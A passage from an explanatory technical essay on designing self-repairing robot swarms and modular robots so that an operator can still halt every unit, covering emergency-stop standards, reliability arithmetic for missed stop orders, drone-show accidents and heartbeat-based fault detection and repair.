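# Designing self-repairing robot collectives that remain reliably stoppable

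## What robot collectives are and what it means to stop one

A robot collective is a group of robots that does a task together. The robots may be separate machines, such as drones flying in the same area, or units that lock together into one body. Engineers want collectives for work that spreads over a wide area or lasts a long time, such as searching a disaster site, monitoring water pollution, fighting forest fires or repairing structures in space. They design collectives to keep working when some of the robots break down or lose contact. A person in charge must also be able to halt the whole group, because robots that move among people, boats and aircraft can hurt someone. Several of the features that keep a collective working through failures also make it harder to halt.

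Most of the evidence comes from laboratories and field trials. Winfield, Swana and colleagues knew of no commercial deployment of a robot swarm when they wrote *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (2025), though research projects had demonstrated a range of uses.

### Swarms and modular robots

A swarm is a collective of separate robots, each acting mainly on what it senses nearby and hears from its neighbours. In *Swarm Robotics*, Şahin (2005) proposed defining it as a large number of fairly simple robots whose collective behaviour emerges from their local interactions with each other and their surroundings. "Large" is a loose term, since Şahin thought most researchers would accept a group of 10 to 20.

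Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023) flew a much bigger collective of 100 quadcopters over a circle 125 metres in radius in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*. Each drone flew to one random point after another on the edge of the circle while avoiding the others. Ten times a second, it broadcast its position, velocity, target and state of health over a weak WiFi radio. The broadcasts mostly reached only nearby drones, and reception began to degrade beyond about 80 metres. A small onboard computer used the broadcasts it received to calculate a velocity that would avoid the neighbouring drones, then passed it to the autopilot. No computer on the ground planned the routes, and no drones collided.

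A self-reconfiguring modular robot consists of units, called modules, that attach to one another, detach and move over one another, so that the same parts can take different shapes. M-TRAN, an older system, could change from a four-legged walker into something like a caterpillar. *MODUR* (Gu, Lam and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which scissor linkages drive each module's connectors, so a module can change its own shape as well as its place in the larger body. The physical connection between modules matters a good deal for stopping, because a halted module, unlike a halted floor robot, may be holding up the modules above it.

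Redundancy means that a collective has more robots than the task needs, or robots similar enough that when one fails, another can do its work. Şahin compares this to ants in a kitchen, which are extremely hard to get rid of, and concludes that redundancy makes the individuals dispensable. Winfield and colleagues add that swarm robots usually have no fixed roles, so the group can redeploy whichever robots remain without anyone assigning new jobs.

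Under decentralised control, no single fixed robot or computer directs the others. Every robot runs its own copy of the control program on local information, as the quadcopters did. Balázs and colleagues object to central control because a central controller is a single point of failure and needs very stable communication. Another reason to decentralise is scale, since the team raised the number of drones in simulation to 5,000 without increasing the computing load on any one of them. The drawback is that the operator cannot halt the swarm by shutting down a central computer. Robots under decentralised control can still share a radio channel, however, and an order to stop could use it. Şahin accepts a global channel for loading a program onto the whole swarm, provided the robots do not coordinate through it, and a ground station sent positioning corrections to the quadcopters throughout their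 flight.

A robot collective repairs itself when it recovers its function or shape without human help after some members fail. A modular robot can do this by moving the gap left by a missing module through its body, step by step, to where a working module can fill it. A network of mobile robots can send a less important member to reconnect groups that have lost contact. *Stress-Sharing for Decentralized Fault Repair in Modular Spacecraft* (2026) reviews both approaches. Some of this work has been tested only in simulation. *TransforMARS* (2025) presents a method by which joined flying robots carry faulty units to new places in the formation, and notes that nobody had yet reported a successful real-world reconfiguration of such robots.

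Automatic restart is a simpler form of recovery, and it already runs on hardware. The 96-robot fleet in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) depends on cloud software, so its control is not decentralised. At 11:24 robot 20 lost the link to a motion sensor in its base. It took 11 minutes to restart in place and was back at work at 11:37, while the other robots kept working. Software that restarts robots automatically needs a way to tell a robot that crashed from one that someone stopped on purpose.

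### How a single machine stops

*Safety of machinery* (2015), the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 13850, sets general rules for emergency stops. One human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The function must always be available and must override everything else the machine is doing, except other protective functions such as releasing a trapped person. The stop holds until someone resets it by hand. No start command may take effect before then, and the reset itself must not set the machine moving. The stop must add no hazards of its own, and the person at the button should not have to weigh the consequences before pressing it.

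By default, each stop device covers the whole machine. ISO allows narrower coverage where stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards or disrupt production needlessly, and asks designers to consider what part of the machine is visible. This works for a factory line, which has a fixed outline, but a swarm spread over a harbour has no such outline and its members keep changing places.

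A companion standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. Category 0 cuts power to the motors at once. Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then cuts it. Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but the power stays on afterwards. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* and Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* both give these definitions. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a category 0 stop can throw a robot arm off its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as it can, whereas in a category 1 stop the arm stays on the path until it stops moving. ISO lists only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, and *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the component maker wenglor, explicitly excludes category 2.

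Category 0 suits a wheeled robot on a level floor, which brakes or coasts to a stop without power and stays there. A drone in flight would fall if it lost power, so it needs something closer to category 1, in which it descends and lands before cutting its motors. The quadcopters of Balázs and colleagues had an onboard fail-safe that flew them home or landed them immediately, depending on how severe the error was. Category 2 suits robots that need power to hold still, such as a walking humanoid or a module whose motors bear the weight of its neighbours.

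In an emergency, robots of this last kind need the stop that the emergency rules leave out. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, encountered this problem at Siemens when they built a work cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Their stop command makes the robot stand and balance, since cutting its power in mid-stride would make it fall. They tentatively liken this response to category 1, but the robot keeps drawing power to balance, which looks more like category 2 by the definitions above.

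Even a powered stop can be the wrong one if a humanoid is running, turning hard or off the ground when the command comes, because forcing it to stay upright can be worse than a controlled fall. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) tests a stop controller for these situations. The controller brought a simulated G1 humanoid to a stable stand from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states, but failed to do so from the other 6,500 or so.

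Designers have to choose a safe state for each type of robot, meaning the physical condition in which it does the least harm once halted, such as braked, landed, balanced, or holding its load. In a mixed collective, one stop order has to trigger different actions in different types of robot.

### Four tests for stopping a whole collective

An example collective has 100 battery-powered robots that exchange messages with their neighbours every 100 milliseconds, and one authorised operator (a person entitled to halt and restart them) with a transmitter. Balázs and colleagues used the same number of drones and the same message rate. Each robot carries its own battery, so the operator has no common supply to switch off and depends on a stop order, a message or signal telling the robots to halt. The stop must reach every robot, act within a known time and last until an authorised reset, and only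 authorised people must be able to command it.

A complete stop includes every robot, so halting 99 out of 100 is a failure. The remaining robot may be out of radio range or behind a building. It may also have a partial failure, a fault that disables some functions and leaves others working, which is dangerous if the receiver fails while the motors still run. The operator may not notice. *Auto-HSI* (2026), a study of how people steer small swarms, gave operators a view of the robots from above, but warns that operators in the field are highly unlikely to have one. Accounting for every robot afterwards can also be difficult. Balázs and colleagues could retrieve flight logs from only 97 of their 100 drones.

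The key measure is the stop delay, the time from the operator's action until the last robot stops moving. Physics determines a fair part of it. Balázs and colleagues simulated drones flying at 8 metres per second, with a reaction delay of 1 second and a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. Each drone travels 8 metres before it begins to brake and 8²/(2 × 6) ≈ 5.3 metres while braking, so it stops about 13.3 metres and 2.3 seconds after the order arrives. Each second the order takes to reach the drone adds another 8 metres.

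Measurements of a radio link capture only part of this interval. *Athena* (2026) describes a tracked rescue robot whose remote emergency stop was switched 1,000 times in each of five settings, including one through a building wall at 12 metres. The link worked reliably, and at worst its delay doubled the human reaction time. But the measurements cover how long the power took to come back on. The reasoning was that a message's content hardly affects its travel time. The measured delay therefore leaves out how long the robot takes to lose power and stop rolling. It also covers only one robot, and a collective's stop delay is that of its slowest robot.

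A latched stop is one that a robot leaves only after a deliberate, authorised reset. The work cell of Ding and colleagues uses a latched stop. After any stop, the operator must clear the cause and then confirm on a control screen before the robot may move again. In the 100-robot collective, every robot needs its own latch, which must stay set despite messages from neighbours, repair software and stray start commands.

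Anyone nearby can often stop an ordinary machine. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study, Perez (2026) uses the escalator as the simplest case: anyone present may press the button because the hazard is easy to see and stopping is generally safe. Open access can still fail because people don't press the button when they should, or press it needlessly and injure riders. In February 2026, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it. A radio order to 100 drones has a much wider effect than an escalator button. A stranger able to send it could ground all of them, and a stranger able to send the reset could start a halted collective while people were walking among the robots. Both commands need protection that does not delay an operator who has good reason to send them.

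### The basic conflict

The collective can do its task without most of its robots, but it has stopped only when every robot has stopped. If five of the 100 miss an instruction about their work, the other 95 cover for them and perhaps nobody notices. If five miss the stop order, those five keep moving. Depending on their programming, they may treat the halted 95 as failed and spread out to take over their work. Şahin counts it as a merit that a swarm keeps operating when part of it is destroyed, but the same property is a problem for an operator who has managed to halt only part of a swarm. Perez sees a similar difficulty in distributed software, where a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Adding robots makes the task less vulnerable to failures but, other things equal, raises the chance that at least one robot misses the order.

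Redundancy can also help the operator stop the collective, because robots that pass messages to their neighbours can relay a stop order around a dead radio by many routes. Stragglers matter more in some collectives than in others, since five drones over a crowd are a danger while five small sensors adrift in a harbour are a nuisance.

### What the safe-swarm checklist asks

*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020), an early attempt to organise swarm safety, uses a harbour as its setting. It lists ten questions for engineers to answer before a swarm leaves the laboratory. Six cover physical harm, unsafe behaviour and security, each once for the single robot and once for the whole swarm. Of the other four, two concern ethics and law, one is whether the swarm's failures can be analysed, and one concerns the user's control.

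Hunt and Hauert apply the question on control, "Can the users interact with the swarm to prevent unwanted behaviour?", to an imagined swarm of 100 small floating robots. These "bubblebots" spread over an enclosed harbour and light up to show where the water is polluted. Hunt and Hauert answer that an operator on the harbourside broadcasts a message, which travels throughout the swarm, and the robots then move to one area of the harbour to be collected.

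This is a recall more than a halt, since the robots keep moving after the order. That seems sensible for bubblebots, because a floating robot without power drifts. But the recall deliberately gathers the robots in one place, and in their answer on physical harm from the swarm, Hunt and Hauert warn that such accumulation could damage boats or the harbour and propose safeguards against dense gathering.

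The answer does little to meet the four tests. Hunt and Hauert describe no way to check that all 100 robots received the message or came in. A bubblebot that loses power or has a broken sensor or motor turns off, which is fairly safe but leaves it out in the harbour. They do not discuss a robot whose radio alone has failed, and they give no time limit or reset procedure. They say more about authority, proposing to secure the communication channels against hijacking and give every robot a "swarm signature" that separates members from outsiders. But that signature would identify only robots, not the operator. The article is short, however, and Hunt and Hauert call their checklist preliminary.

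Winfield and colleagues, including Hauert, later adopted the ten questions unchanged and classed the one on control under "controllability". They also built a procedure around it, in which designers plan the equipment for recovering the entire swarm along with the robots. After an accident that causes harm, the operating team may trigger a full swarm extraction, which shuts down operations and removes the robots. An independent team then investigates, and the swarm resumes work only after the operators have carried out the investigators' recommendations.

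## Why extra robots make a complete stop harder

Reliability engineers use the k-out-of-N model for a system that can lose some of its parts. The system has N parts and works as long as at least k of them do. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, applied the model to a swarm, with robots as the parts. They assumed that robots fail independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If a robot runs for an average time M before it fails, it is still working after time t with probability r = e^(−t/M). The chance that enough robots are left for the task is then

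P(at least k of N work) = Σ C(N, i) × r^i × (1 − r)^(N − i), summed from i = k to i = N

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. The formula adds the chance that exactly k robots work, the chance that exactly k + 1 work, and so on up to all N.

Their swarm had ten robots and needed at least five working. They took M to be eight hours, a figure from a two-year record of failures in 13 robots from three manufacturers. After 100 minutes, each robot has an 81% chance of still working. The chance that at least five still work is 99.5%, but the chance that all ten do is about 12%.

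A complete stop is the case where k equals N. The sum then reduces to one term, r^N, where r is now the probability that a single robot obeys the stop order. Every added robot makes that term smaller. In *Crazyswarm*, a talk on software for flying drones together, Hönig (2021) used the same arithmetic to illustrate why few laboratories could operate more than ten robots in 2015. If each robot works 90% of the time, all ten work together only 35% of the time.

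### Faults that matter for the task and for the stop

The faults that threaten a stop differ from those that threaten the task. For example, a wheeled robot with a flat battery cannot work, but it has stopped. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) listed the possible faults of a robot in a swarm that stays together by exchanging wireless messages, then judged how each would affect the group. The right-hand column below is an inference from their descriptions and applies to robots on level ground.

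| Fault in one robot | Effect on the task, from Winfield and Nembrini | Effect on a complete stop |
|---|---|---|
| Everything fails | Least serious: the others steer around it | None, since the robot has already stopped |
| Motors fail, radio works | Most serious: it can hold the whole swarm back | Little, though it may turn on the spot if one motor still runs |
| Radio fails, motors work | Minor: the robot wanders off | Most serious: it cannot hear the order and keeps moving |

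Winfield and Nembrini remarked that a wandering robot might be undesirable in some circumstances. One of these is when an operator is trying to clear an area of moving robots.

They also proposed a reliability formula in which one robot with failed motors is enough to ruin the task:

R = (1 − p₁)^N − p₆^N

Here p₁ is the probability that a robot loses only its motors, and p₆ is the probability that it fails completely. Adding robots shrinks the second term, because all of them are less likely to fail completely, but it also shrinks the first. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₆ = 0.1, the best swarm size is only three or four, and at 100 robots R has fallen to about 90%. Winfield and Nembrini attached a "clear health warning" to this result, and it seems unlikely that one bad robot ruins every task. But one bad robot is enough to prevent a complete stop, so the first term is the right formula for that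 case.

### The chance that at least one robot misses the order

Suppose each robot misses a stop order with probability p, independently of the others. All N robots receive it with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one misses it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.001, this is about 9.5% for 100 robots and 63% for 1,000. To reduce the risk for 1,000 robots to one in a thousand, each robot could miss no more than about one order in a million.

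Repeating the stop order is a simple way to reduce the risk of an incomplete stop, at least on paper. If the operator sends it m times and the misses are independent, a robot misses every copy with probability p^m. Two copies cut the risk of an incomplete stop to 0.01% for 100 robots and 0.1% for 1,000. However, any robot that needs the second copy stops later. If the copies are 100 milliseconds apart, a drone flying at 8 metres per second travels another 0.8 metres before it receives the second.

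When copies of a command are sent very close together, their losses are not independent. In *Crazyswarm*, Preiss, Hönig and colleagues flew 49 miniature quadcopters indoors and broadcast commands such as take-off several times without waiting for confirmation. To choose the spacing, they sent 10,000 packets to six of the drones, once with 3 milliseconds between packets and once with 10. The drones missed about 7% of the packets either way. At 10 milliseconds nearly all the losses were single packets, but at 3 milliseconds 86% of the lost packets belonged to runs of three. If losses at that rate were independent, any three packets in a row would all be lost about 0.03% of the time. By the team's counts, this happened about 2% of the time at the 3-millisecond spacing, roughly sixty times as often.

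The pattern fits interruptions of about 10 milliseconds, and repeating a packet still works if the repeats continue for longer than the interruption. No drone missed more than three packets in a row, so Preiss and colleagues concluded that a packet sent five times, 3 milliseconds apart, would probably reach every drone.

### Misses with a common cause

Some causes of missed stop commands outlast any practical number of repeats. Suppose that a tenth of the misses in the 100-robot example come from something lasting, such as a dead receiver or a robot parked behind a steel hull. Each robot then has a 0.0001 chance of missing every copy, so the risk of an incomplete stop never falls below about 1%. Repetition can therefore cut the risk only roughly tenfold, whereas if misses were independent, the second copy alone would cut it almost a thousandfold.

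A single cause, such as a jammer or a software fault, can also affect many robots at once. Suppose all 100 robots run the same program, and there is a 0.001 chance that a fault in it makes every one of them ignore the order. Each robot still misses the order with probability 0.001, but the chance of an incomplete stop falls from 9.5% to 0.1% because the misses all happen together. If the fault occurs, however, all 100 robots keep moving. The operator therefore needs to know both the chance of an incomplete stop and how many robots are likely to keep moving.

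An obstacle that weakens one radio link can weaken nearby links too, so their failures are only partly independent. Agrawal and Patwari (2008), in *Correlated Link Shadow Fading in Multi-hop Wireless Networks*, placed 16 small radios in a grid on a classroom floor and scattered ten foil-covered cardboard boxes among them. They measured the signal between every pair of radios for 15 random layouts of the boxes. Links that ran close together tended to weaken together, with a correlation of at most 0.33. In their analysis of networks of three and four radios, where messages could travel by more than one route, treating the links as independent could underestimate the chance of losing contact by a factor of two or more. Robots that relay a stop order around an obstacle probably gain less from each extra route than a simple count of routes implies.

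Wind was the common cause at a drone light show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne in July 2023. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) describes what happened (an RPA is a remotely piloted aircraft). The drones flew into wind more than twice as strong as their published limit, drifted out of position and began to collide. At 18:31:43 the pilot ordered the swarm to hold its position, but no drone received the command because the pilot had not selected any. A second attempt five seconds later reached every drone still connected to the ground computer. Less than a minute after that, the computer lost connection with almost 400 drones within 20 seconds. Seven of those still connected were trying to continue the show, and the pilot had to order them home separately. In total, 427 of the 500 drones went into the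 harbour.

A model that assumes misses are independent would have assigned almost no probability to an order reaching none of its recipients, or to the loss of 400 links in 20 seconds. Both happened for ordinary reasons, the first because of a typing mistake and the second because of bad weather.

At a 500-drone show in Orlando in December 2024, the common cause was a data error. The operator had not sent out the file with the final flight paths, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. Drones collided soon after take-off, and one struck and seriously injured a child. The pilot then considered pausing the show, but judged it safer to let the remaining drones finish, given the steps involved in a pause and the paths they would have to fly. A pause might have been more dangerous even if it had reached every drone.

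### Ten robots and a beacon

Most of the evidence on how a swarm copes with members that have stopped comes from trials by Bjerknes and Winfield. They used ten e-pucks, small wheeled laboratory robots, which had to travel as a group to an infrared beacon. Each robot flashed an infrared signal and kept a short distance from its neighbours. After 2.5 seconds without having to avoid anything, it turned towards the middle of the group, which it estimated from the flashes. Robots with a clear view of the beacon kept slightly farther from their neighbours than robots in the shadow of others, and this difference made the group move towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. No robot could sense the beacon's direction on its own, and the effect appeared only with five or more robots.

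Bjerknes and Winfield then deliberately disabled one or two robots. In a complete failure, the robot stopped working entirely. In a motor-only failure, it stood still or turned on the spot but kept sensing and flashing. They measured the time from the failure until the last robot of the moving group escaped the influence of the failed ones, and called this the self-repair time. The baseline is the time the group would need to leave a robot behind if the failure did not slow the group. They ran each case ten times.

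| Failed robots | Mean time to leave them behind | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no delay from the failure | 328 s | 174 s |
| One complete failure | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two complete failures | 453 s | 172 s |
| One motor-only failure | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two motor-only failures | 1,279 s | Not given; the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

With ten runs and so much spread, the gap between 328 and 387 seconds could easily be chance, but the jump to 879 seconds is much harder to explain that way. A dead robot is just an obstacle, but a robot that has lost only its motors still flashes, so its neighbours treat it as part of the group and keep turning back towards it. Winfield and Nembrini had predicted this effect and called it anchoring. In one run a healthy robot stayed behind, circling the failed one. With two motor-only failures, the swarm broke down completely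 in four runs, and in the other six up to three healthy robots stayed behind.

Larger swarms take longer to break free of a failed robot because their speed is proportional to 1/√N and their diameter to √N, where N is the number of robots. A robot can fail anywhere in the swarm, so the swarm must move half its diameter on average to leave it behind. Dividing that distance by the speed gives a time proportional to N. Ten robots took 879 seconds, or 87.9 seconds per robot.

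More robots can fail while the swarm is pulling clear. Forty robots would need 40 × 87.9 = 3,516 seconds, or about 59 minutes, to do so. If a robot lasts eight hours on average, it has an 11.5% chance of failing in that time, so the expected number of failures is 4.6. Based on their trials, Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that a swarm can recover if no more than 10% of its robots have failed, which is four out of 40. The swarm's reliability in the model is therefore only 0.5, or about an even chance of staying within that limit. If each robot lasts 24 hours on average instead of eight, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 grows from 20 robots to 70.

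The figure of 0.5 is a worst case, calculated as if every breakdown were a motor-only failure, though many real ones would be less harmful. The calculation also applies the 10% limit for swarms of ten to swarms of any size. Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledged that the true reliability could be higher or lower. They had stronger grounds for their broader conclusion that adding robots to a swarm of this kind eventually makes the task less likely to succeed.

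### What a partly stopped swarm might do

Many stop orders would cut a robot's motors but leave its radio and sensors on, so that the operator can find the robot and restart it later. This is much the same state as a motor-only failure. If the order reaches only some of the swarm, the halted robots may anchor the rest. This is an inference from the e-puck trials, which included no stop orders.

Anchoring would not make the remaining robots safe. The healthy e-puck that stayed behind kept circling its failed neighbour, and a person who walked up to a group of halted robots could meet one still moving among them. From a distance, the operator might see that the swarm had stopped advancing and wrongly conclude that the stop order had worked.

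Swarms whose members depend less on one another would probably behave differently. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, simulated wheeled robots that collected items in an arena 10 metres square and returned them to a base. In runs where the robots worked in open space and knew their own positions, each robot in a fault-free group of ten typically brought back 10 items in 15 minutes. When six of the ten developed motor faults, the healthy four brought back 11 each. An order that halted six of these robots would presumably leave the other four working as fast as before.

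Halted robots can still get in the way. O'Keeffe also ran the simulation with three corridors, each 2 metres wide, between the base and the items. When faulty robots shut down where they stood and new ones replaced them, the halted robots piled up and could block the corridors entirely. O'Keeffe points out that shutting a robot down completely does end the anchoring, because it no longer attracts its neighbours.

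A distinct "halted" signal seems better than having halted robots fall silent. A silent robot cannot report that it has stopped, and its neighbours may take the missing heartbeat (the regular message that shows it is working) as a sign of failure and send a replacement. With a "halted" signal, neighbours could steer around the robot without treating it as a member of the group or as a failed robot, and the operator could still count it.

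### Mixed hardware

One defence against faults that all the robots share is to build the collective from different kinds of robots. In *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms*, a review of research on such mixed swarms, Joshi, Chu and colleagues (2026) argue that whatever disables one robot in a swarm of identical robots is likely to disable the others in the same way. Their best example is the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US government competition in underground exploration. Dust in the tunnels obscured the cameras' view but left laser scanners largely unaffected, so teams that carried both completed tasks that camera-only teams failed. When one team lost some of its flying scouts, its four-legged robots took over part of their work.

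Some of the other evidence gives weaker support for variety. Joshi and colleagues note that the studies they reviewed are hard to compare because they have no common measure of performance. In one of their own simulations, a mixed swarm covered a map sooner than a uniform one, but the mixed swarm had faster drones in place of some of the standard ones, so the result may show only that faster drones cover more ground. Specialisation also means that losing the only robot of its type can remove a whole capability, so the k-out-of-N model has to apply to each type separately.

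Joshi and colleagues define resilience as the swarm's performance under each type of failure, divided by its normal performance and averaged over all the types. An average is a reasonable measure of task performance but would be a poor measure of stopping, because a swarm that halts properly under nine types of failure and keeps running under the tenth would still score well.

The difficulties of running a swarm with different types of robot also apply to stopping one. Aircraft use radio, while underwater vehicles use sound, so a gateway robot may have to translate between them. Each type also needs its own low-level controller. A stop order therefore needs a separate implementation for each type, with its own receiver, message format and safe state, and engineers have to check every implementation.

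Suppose each implementation has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes its robots ignore the stop order. If 100 robots share one implementation, there is a 1% chance that all 100 keep moving. If they are split into four types of 25, each with its own implementation and independent faults, the chance that at least one type keeps moving is 1 − 0.99^4, or about 3.9%, though usually only 25 robots would be involved. On average, one robot keeps moving in either case. Using four types makes an incomplete stop about four times as likely but greatly reduces the chance that all 100 robots keep moving.

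How robots are connected can also affect how hard they are to stop. *Environmental resilience via morphological diversity within machines* (2026) cites research in biology, psychology and engineering which found that diversity alone does not make a group resilient. Resilient groups also limit how far a local failure can spread, partly by linking their members in modules. The boundaries between modules could also delay a stop order that has to pass from one to the next.

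Varying the design of the receivers makes a complete stop more likely, and it does so more directly when the variety is inside each robot. If a robot has two receivers of different design, and either can halt it, it misses the order only when both fail. If each receiver has a 0.001 chance of failing, independently of the other, a robot misses an average of one order in a million, and the risk of an incomplete stop for 1,000 robots falls from 63% to 0.1%.

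## How a collective detects and replaces failed robots

When robots fail, the rest of a collective can continue with fewer robots or repair itself. *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (Alattas, Patel and Sobh, 2017) describes self-repair in a modular robot as detecting the failed module, ejecting it and putting a spare in its place. This requires spare modules and a body that can rearrange itself. Swarms often follow these steps less strictly. Separate robots can drive around a failed one instead of ejecting it, and a collective without spares can rearrange the surviving robots.

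An operator who may have to stop the collective needs to know what signal starts a repair, because a robot halted on purpose can give the same signal as a broken one. The operator also needs to know whether the repair ends by itself, because robots keep moving until it ends.

### Self-diagnosis and diagnosis by neighbours

A robot can look for faults in itself, or its neighbours can look for them. Christensen's doctoral dissertation, *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots*, developed both approaches. The first assumes that a hardware fault changes the flow of sensor readings and the actions of the control program, even if no sensor measures the fault directly. Christensen recorded this flow from real robots doing three tasks, both in normal operation and after deliberately introducing a fault. Neural networks trained on the recordings learned to tell the two conditions apart. Christensen measured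 how quickly the networks detected a fault and how often they raised a false alarm, and found that a single network could detect several faults in both sensors and motors.

Self-diagnosis cannot detect every fault. A robot with a dead battery cannot run the diagnosis, and the diagnosis cannot detect a fault that has not yet affected the robot's behaviour. For example, a robot waiting in place gives no sign that its motors have failed. A broken stop receiver is just as hard to notice before someone sends a stop order, unless the designers include a separate test for it.

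*From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots* (Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo, 2009) describes a way for robots to detect failed neighbours, inspired by firefly species that flash in unison. Each robot flashes its lights at regular intervals and adjusts its timing to the flashes around it until the group is in step. It can then predict when its neighbours should flash and notice if one stays dark. In trials with real robots and in simulation, the working robots identified the failed ones correctly and in good time.

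The dissertation joins the two approaches by treating every missing flash as a fault. A robot may go dark because a fault has disabled its lights or computer, or it may diagnose a less serious fault in itself and stop flashing deliberately to inform its neighbours. Such self-diagnosis could help with the anchoring that Bjerknes and Winfield observed, in which a robot with dead motors kept signalling and held the healthy ones back. Neighbours that relied on flashes alone would take such a robot for healthy, but self-diagnosis would let it stop flashing.

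In this scheme, a missing flash triggers a repair. The experiments only simulated the repairs, and under that assumption the collective survived fairly high failure rates. A repair ends when the repaired robot flashes again, but the robots keep watching, so the next missing flash triggers another.

Robots can also detect a faulty neighbour by how it moves. In *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017), robots observe one another and learn to distinguish normal behaviour from abnormal. The faulty robot does not have to send a special signal, so this method can catch one whose lights or radio still work.

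Inspired by locusts, Shefi (2025) applied a similar idea to swarms that travel together. The robots move intermittently, which makes it easier to spot and avoid a neighbour that fails to keep up. The method tolerates mistakes about which robots are faulty, and it made simulated swarms much more resilient. The swarm bypasses a faulty robot without replacing it, so there is no repair to complete, and the checks continue for as long as the swarm travels.

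### How long to wait for a heartbeat

Two methods described below for physically joined robots start a repair when heartbeats stop arriving, and their designers have to decide how long to wait before treating a robot as failed. If the wait is too short, ordinary radio losses trigger unnecessary repairs, and if it is too long, the collective keeps relying on a failed robot.

Suppose that 100 radio links each carry ten heartbeats a second and that 7% of the heartbeats go missing, the loss rate that Preiss and colleagues measured for broadcasts to their drones. If the losses are independent and k misses in a row count as a failure, the expected number of false alarms per link in an hour is

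36,000 × 0.93 × 0.07^k

The first number is the heartbeats sent in an hour, and the factor 0.93 ensures that each run of losses counts only once. With k = 3, the 100 links produce about 1,150 false alarms an hour. With k = 5 they produce between five and six, and with k = 8 only about one every three weeks. Waiting for eight misses delays the detection of a real failure by 0.8 seconds. Radio losses tend to come in bursts, as they did when Preiss and colleagues sent packets close together, so a real system would probably need to wait for more misses than this calculation suggests.

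Waiting longer before declaring a silent robot failed reduces false alarms from brief signal losses, but it does not reveal why a robot stays silent. The robot may have failed completely, it may have lost only its radio, or a network partition may have cut it off while it works normally. In the last two cases, the collective may replace a robot that is still moving.

### Repairing a body that has one brain robot

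In *Mergeable nervous systems for robots*, Mathews, Christensen and colleagues (2017) used heartbeats to repair a body made of robots that grip one another. Each robot is a round, wheeled machine 17 centimetres across with its own computer, camera and gripper. The joined robots form a tree. The brain robot is at the root and makes the decisions for the whole body. Every other robot has one parent and may have children.

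Each robot stores a description of itself and of every robot below it in the tree, including their positions and any broken sensors or motors. If the body splits, the top robot of each piece already has the information it needs to act as that piece's brain. When two bodies join, the brain of the attaching body hands control to the other body's brain. A single message then travels up the tree to the remaining brain, and each robot on the way adds details of the local connections, so the brain receives a description of the whole new body. One robot therefore controls the body at any time, but that role can pass to another robot.

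The brain robot sends heartbeats at a fixed rate. Every other robot acknowledges each heartbeat to its parent and passes it on to its children. A robot treats its parent as failed if heartbeats stop arriving, and treats a child as failed if that child's acknowledgements stop. Each heartbeat also specifies how often to expect the next ones and what to do if a fault appears.

One failure could break up the whole body if every robot waited equally long for a heartbeat before detaching. Take a chain in which brain robot A is the parent of B, B of C, and C of D. If A failed, heartbeats would stop reaching B, C and D, and each would treat its own parent as failed and detach. Mathews and colleagues therefore offset the times at which robots check for a missing heartbeat. B reacts first, becomes the brain of the remaining chain and starts sending its own heartbeats before C and D time out. The drawback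 is presumably that robots deep in a large tree must wait longer to react when their own parent fails.

To demonstrate repair, Mathews and colleagues programmed eight robots to assemble into a Y shape and then introduced a fault in the brain robot. The three robots attached to it detected the missing heartbeats and detached, and each became the brain of a separate body. The three bodies then merged into one, with one brain robot and a shape as close as possible to the original. An attaching robot grips the robot that becomes its parent, so a child can detach from a failed parent without the parent's help.

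In the second part of the experiment, a robot elsewhere in the body failed. The body detached the part containing it and recruited two new robots to restore the original shape, whereas the first repair had rearranged the surviving robots.

The heartbeats detect only total failures. A robot with dead motors but a working radio still acknowledges heartbeats, so it appears healthy. Each robot therefore has to detect its own partial failures, by whatever method its designers choose, and report them up the tree so that the robots above it can allow for them.

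A missing heartbeat or acknowledgement triggers the repair, which ends when the robots have formed the shape that their rules specify. Mathews and colleagues wrote those rules by hand for this experiment, and they note that the right sequence depends on the task and the shape. A rule that requires two spares would need a time limit or an alternative shape in case no spares are available. An operator who cut the brain robot's power would start this repair and leave the other seven robots running.

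### Restoring a shape or a connection

Several earlier methods for modular robots aimed to restore a particular shape. Alattas and colleagues classify the Crystalline robot as a lattice robot, meaning that its modules sit on a regular grid. The modules move by expanding and contracting, and the robot's designers worked out repairs in which the body pushes out a failed module and brings in a spare. S-DASH, a method by Rubenstein and Shen, needs no spares because the surviving robots form the same shape at a smaller size. In both cases, repair begins when a module is lost and ends when the shape is complete, provided that the collective can reach that shape.

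*Stress-Sharing for Decentralized Fault Repair in Modular Spacecraft* prioritizes reconnecting the surviving modules over restoring the original shape. Its method is modelled on wound healing, in which cells migrate towards an injury without central direction. No module has a map of the spacecraft or a measurement of its own absolute position.

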